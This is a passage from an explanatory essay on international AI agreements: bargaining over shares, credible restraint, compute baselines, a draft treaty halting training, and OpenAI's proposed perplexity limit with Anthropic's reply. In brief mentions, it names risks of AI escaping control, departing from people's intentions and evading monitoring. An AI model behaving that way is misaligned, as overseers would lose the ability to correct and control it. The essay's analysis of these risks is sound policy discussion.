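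This holds only if extra resources matter less to a country that already has plenty. If the value of a share is its square root, a sure 20 per cent is worth about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.20. A sure 4 per cent would be worth as much as that gamble. If value instead rose in proportion to the share, a sure 20 per cent would be worth the same as the gamble, and the only reason for the deal would be to avoid the dangers of the race.

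The square root implies that people have a fairly mild dislike of risk. US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, assume a stronger one. Governments may differ, especially if they care less about how much they have than about having more than their rival.

Such a deal doesn't require equal chances. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that each of two countries would accept instead of racing, under the square-root rule.

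| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

A country that is ahead can still get better terms, and there is less room for a deal as the outcome becomes more certain. Overconfidence can remove that room much earlier. If each country believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 64 per cent of what is being divided, so no division can satisfy both.

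Two countries with even chances of winning would both gain by agreeing to split everything equally, since a sure half is worth 0.71 to each and the gamble 0.50. The harder problem is keeping the agreement once one of them has won. The winner can keep everything, worth 1, or honour the deal and have 0.71, so it will break its promise unless it would lose more than 0.29 by doing so. This is a commitment problem, and no court could enforce the deal against a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The deal will hold only if the loser keeps some means of retaliating or the winner has already made itself unable to cheat.

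Rules may be easier to keep if they are set before anyone has much to give up. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country with a temporary technological lead could seize resources in space and become dominant without attacking anyone. They argue that if international law clearly forbade this, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027.

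### Promises not to exploit an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made that easy. They recommend this restraint for America's own benefit, because a rival that fears for its survival might attack before the United States gains its advantage.

A country can tie its own hands, which means arranging to suffer more if it breaks a promise. A president might publicly vow never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer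 need anything from them.

Sunk costs differ because the government pays them at the start, whether or not it later keeps its word. Mobilising troops in a crisis is partly such a signal, since a bluffing government would be reluctant to pay for it. To signal restraint, the United States might spend heavily on facilities that let its rival inspect American data centres.

Both methods become weak when the potential gain is very large. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting a decisive advantage. If it would lose only 30 by breaking a public promise, it will make the promise and break it later. If it has to give up 30 at the start to look trustworthy, it may do that too. Only a penalty above 100 would make it keep its word once it had the advantage.

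A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to exploit its advantage, so the rival doesn't have to rely on its good intentions. Finke describes one candidate, in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. No country has built such a system, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that some of the more effective mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

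They name two problems that any promise of restraint has to overcome. The power shift problem is that a penalty that matters to a country today may look trivial once that country is much stronger. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine that now seems enormous would matter little. The type shift problem is that a country's intentions change. The United States agreed to the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 under one president and left it in 2018 under another. Even the same leaders might become more aggressive once they could easily dominate a rival.

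The promise doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it. The overall danger is 10 per cent, and a promise that halved the chance of use would reduce it to 5 per cent. That might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until it does. Chinese models are months behind rather than years, so a rival that expects to catch up is the more realistic case.

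Leaving AI to private companies would not reassure a rival in the same way. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power.

### How the baseline decides who benefits

Suppose one country has 70 units of compute and another has 10. Several different rules could be described as a limit on compute, but the gap between the two countries would vary greatly depending on which rule they adopted.

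| Rule | Leader may have | Follower may have | Effect on building before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the level on the day of signature | 70 | 10 | Both rush to buy chips |
| Freeze at the level a year earlier | What it had then | What it had then | Late purchases don't count |
| Everyone may double | 140 | 20 | Both rush to buy chips |
| Equal ceiling at the leader's level | 70 | 70 | The leader gains little by building more |
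| Equal ceiling at the follower's level | 10 | 10 | The leader would have to give up anything it adds |

An agreement can prevent a rush to build before it takes effect by setting its cut-off date in the past, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with 1967. But the stock of AI compute grows so fast that its level on a past date is soon far below the current one. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock a year ago was only 30 per cent of today's, so a freeze at that level would require owners to switch off 70 per cent of their chips.

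Negotiators could avoid this by using the old date to set each country's share of compute instead of an amount. A country that had 10 per cent of the world's compute on that date would get 10 per cent of whatever total the treaty allowed. The parties would then argue about the date, because the American share of new compute has risen since 2024 and an earlier date would give the United States less.

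A cut-off date achieves less for models, because a developer that deleted a newer model would still know how to make it, and nobody could recall weights it had already published. A government could defeat the cut-off just by letting one of its companies publish a model's weights during the talks.

Negotiators might also copy the Antarctic clause and agree that nothing a party builds during the talks can strengthen its claim under the treaty. In Antarctica, stations had little practical value beyond supporting such claims. But a better AI model would leave its owner better off if the talks failed, so each party would still have a reason to build. To remove that incentive, the parties would have to stop building during the talks. A short pause might be easier to agree on than a permanent limit, but the leader would stay ahead while it lasted.

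### A draft treaty that stops new training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty for MIRI. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The limits depend on how many calculations a training run uses:

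| Type of training | Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| Anything within these limits | Above 10²² | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Anything smaller | Below 10²² | No approval needed |

The ban is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many calculations as the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The largest Chinese training runs since then have used about 20 times as much.

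All those models could remain in use. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody could stop people from running models whose weights are already public, but that governments could prevent large modifications. The draft therefore grandfathers models that exist on the day the treaty takes effect. Treaties often take effect months after signature, and a developer that finished a powerful model in that time could keep it. This gives developers an incentive to finish models before the treaty takes effect, which a baseline date in the past would avoid.

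#### Whose position the draft protects

The treaty would protect the American lead among existing models. The best Chinese models are mostly open, so Americans can use them, while American companies keep their weights private. If the treaty took effect today, China could not lawfully train a new model large enough, using the usual methods, to match the best American ones.

But the draft also takes away the main source of that lead, the ability to keep producing better models. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, so 1,600 could complete the largest permitted run in the same time. China has far more chips than that. America's much larger stock would let it run more copies of existing models but give it no advantage in training new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American technological lead.

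The protection would also wear off if research continued. One estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lab could match a model trained with 20 times the permitted computation in less than three years while staying within the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, which is harder to check than chip use.

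The draft gives its most durable advantage to the United States and China together. They would be the only initial members of its executive council, each with a veto, and could add other countries only if both agreed. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips. A country such as India might see this as the same kind of division it rejected in 1968. But the draft treats the United States and China as equals, so a lead of a few months would win neither extra votes.

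### Loosening the limits and leaving

A limit that made sense when the parties signed may become too strict if safety research succeeds. Finke considers how a hypothetical agreement between NATO's members and China to cap training compute could then relax its limit. None of the treaties he reviewed states the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled.

Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must achieve before the cap rises. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they had agreed on specific cuts. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would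 impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for loosening them until later.

Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, by which he means a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished building. Four months is fairly short, since about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in one study required longer notice. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly catch up.

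Such a short notice period favours whichever member can restart fastest. Suppose one member has data centres ready for a huge training run and another would need a year to build them. If the agreement collapsed, the first could begin after four months, eight months before the second. Members would therefore want to keep spare capacity, and the country with the most chips would keep much of its bargaining power even while obeying the cap.

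The five-year term adds to this incentive. If the parties fail to renew, each country's options depend on what it owns near the end of the term, so both would build up before every renewal. Finke warns that developers could use the final period to prepare for a rush. A treaty could reduce the problem by limiting chips as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place, under inspection, so that people could keep using existing AI.

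### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on AI's ability rather than on compute. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Labs would agree on a first limit that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They would also agree on a concrete test of whether they could.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, extended this to a general principle in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want society to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

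The proposed measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37 per cent and the later model 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, which would be a probability of about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be.

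Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, would be a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, which can make the model much more capable afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures he used:

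| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index of overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart.

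Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he warned that a developer could change its training so that the score got worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on the first stage would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

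Training compute is not an easy substitute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, IT之家 reported. The 10²⁶ threshold in California's AI law and China's draft export controls would therefore miss most of that year's models from one of the leading labs.

#### How the limit would treat leaders and followers

Suppose the limit is 0.70, on a scale where lower is more advanced, and the leading lab is at 0.74 and a follower is at 0.80. Both may advance to 0.70, but the leader gets there first and has to wait. If it waits long enough, the follower catches up. An equal ceiling like this reduces the reward for being ahead, provided that it also binds the follower. OpenAI proposes that labs agree among themselves, but a Chinese lab that stayed out could pass the limit while the American labs waited.

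Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, would weaken this effect. A leader waiting at 0.70 could keep using it to improve its model, and its larger supply of chips would still help. A limit on overall ability would cover those improvements too, which is one reason the choice of measure matters beyond engineering. Both companies also have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

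The test for moving past the limit could also favour the leader. A lab with more money and stronger models might be the first to demonstrate the required safeguards, which would free it to move ahead again. That would at least reward a lead in safety, but someone has to judge the evidence. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

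On the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, Dario Amodei proposed that the law let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The delay would slow a leading developer that might otherwise use its model to extend its lead, but an American law would not make Chinese labs wait.

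### Checking what a rival is hiding

Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site that inspectors can visit. A hidden group of 16 H100s would need almost two years to complete the largest training run the treaty allows. A cheat would have to connect many such groups, which would make discovery more likely.

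Finished models are much harder to find, because a model is a file. A company might also secretly train a model after the cut-off and claim that it was older. Developers could prevent this by depositing a digital fingerprint of each model's weights before the cut-off. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the model but would later show that it existed by then, though not whether the developer had other models.

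Inspectors would have to rely on less direct evidence to monitor research. Scher and colleagues propose using interviews, whistleblower protections and each country's own intelligence services. They think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A discovery that greatly reduced the need for chips would still be dangerous, since it might come with little warning.

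Inspection also puts the leader at more risk than the follower, because the leader has more secrets to lose. Before any monitored run, the draft requires the developer to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors may not take data away, but they would remember what they had seen. The leader's rival would also have a veto over the run. Inspections that make a treaty credible could therefore shorten the lead.

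### Why would a leader sign?

A country that is ahead may see little reason to accept rules that remove its advantage. Whether it should sign depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

Suppose two countries are racing, and the leader expects 60 of the 100 points of benefit if there is no catastrophe, while its rival expects 40. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. A treaty would remove that danger and split the benefits evenly, so the leader would prefer it only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in six. If the treaty gave the leader 55 points instead of 50, a chance above one in 12 would be enough. The leader is therefore more likely to accept a treaty that preserves part of its lead, but such a treaty also preserves more of the reward for moving first.

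The result changes if the leader considers a catastrophe worse than getting nothing. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points, a 10 per cent chance of one reduces the value of racing to 44 points for the leader and 26 for its rival. The leader would then accept an even split if the only alternative were no treaty. It would probably still ask for more, and under Nash's rule it would get 59 points.

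Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty, but they expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger. American companies have slowed some of their work without a treaty. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI. Both slowdowns were temporary, and OpenAI complained that a lab that slows down on its own cannot tell whether others are doing the same.

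A leader may lose less by slowing down than it fears. ChinaTalk argues that each step in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so giving up a large part of its compute sets a lab back less than expected. If a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimated, halving the leader's compute would set it back a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own labs. That would make American restraint easier, but it would also give Washington less reason to offer Beijing anything in return for a treaty.
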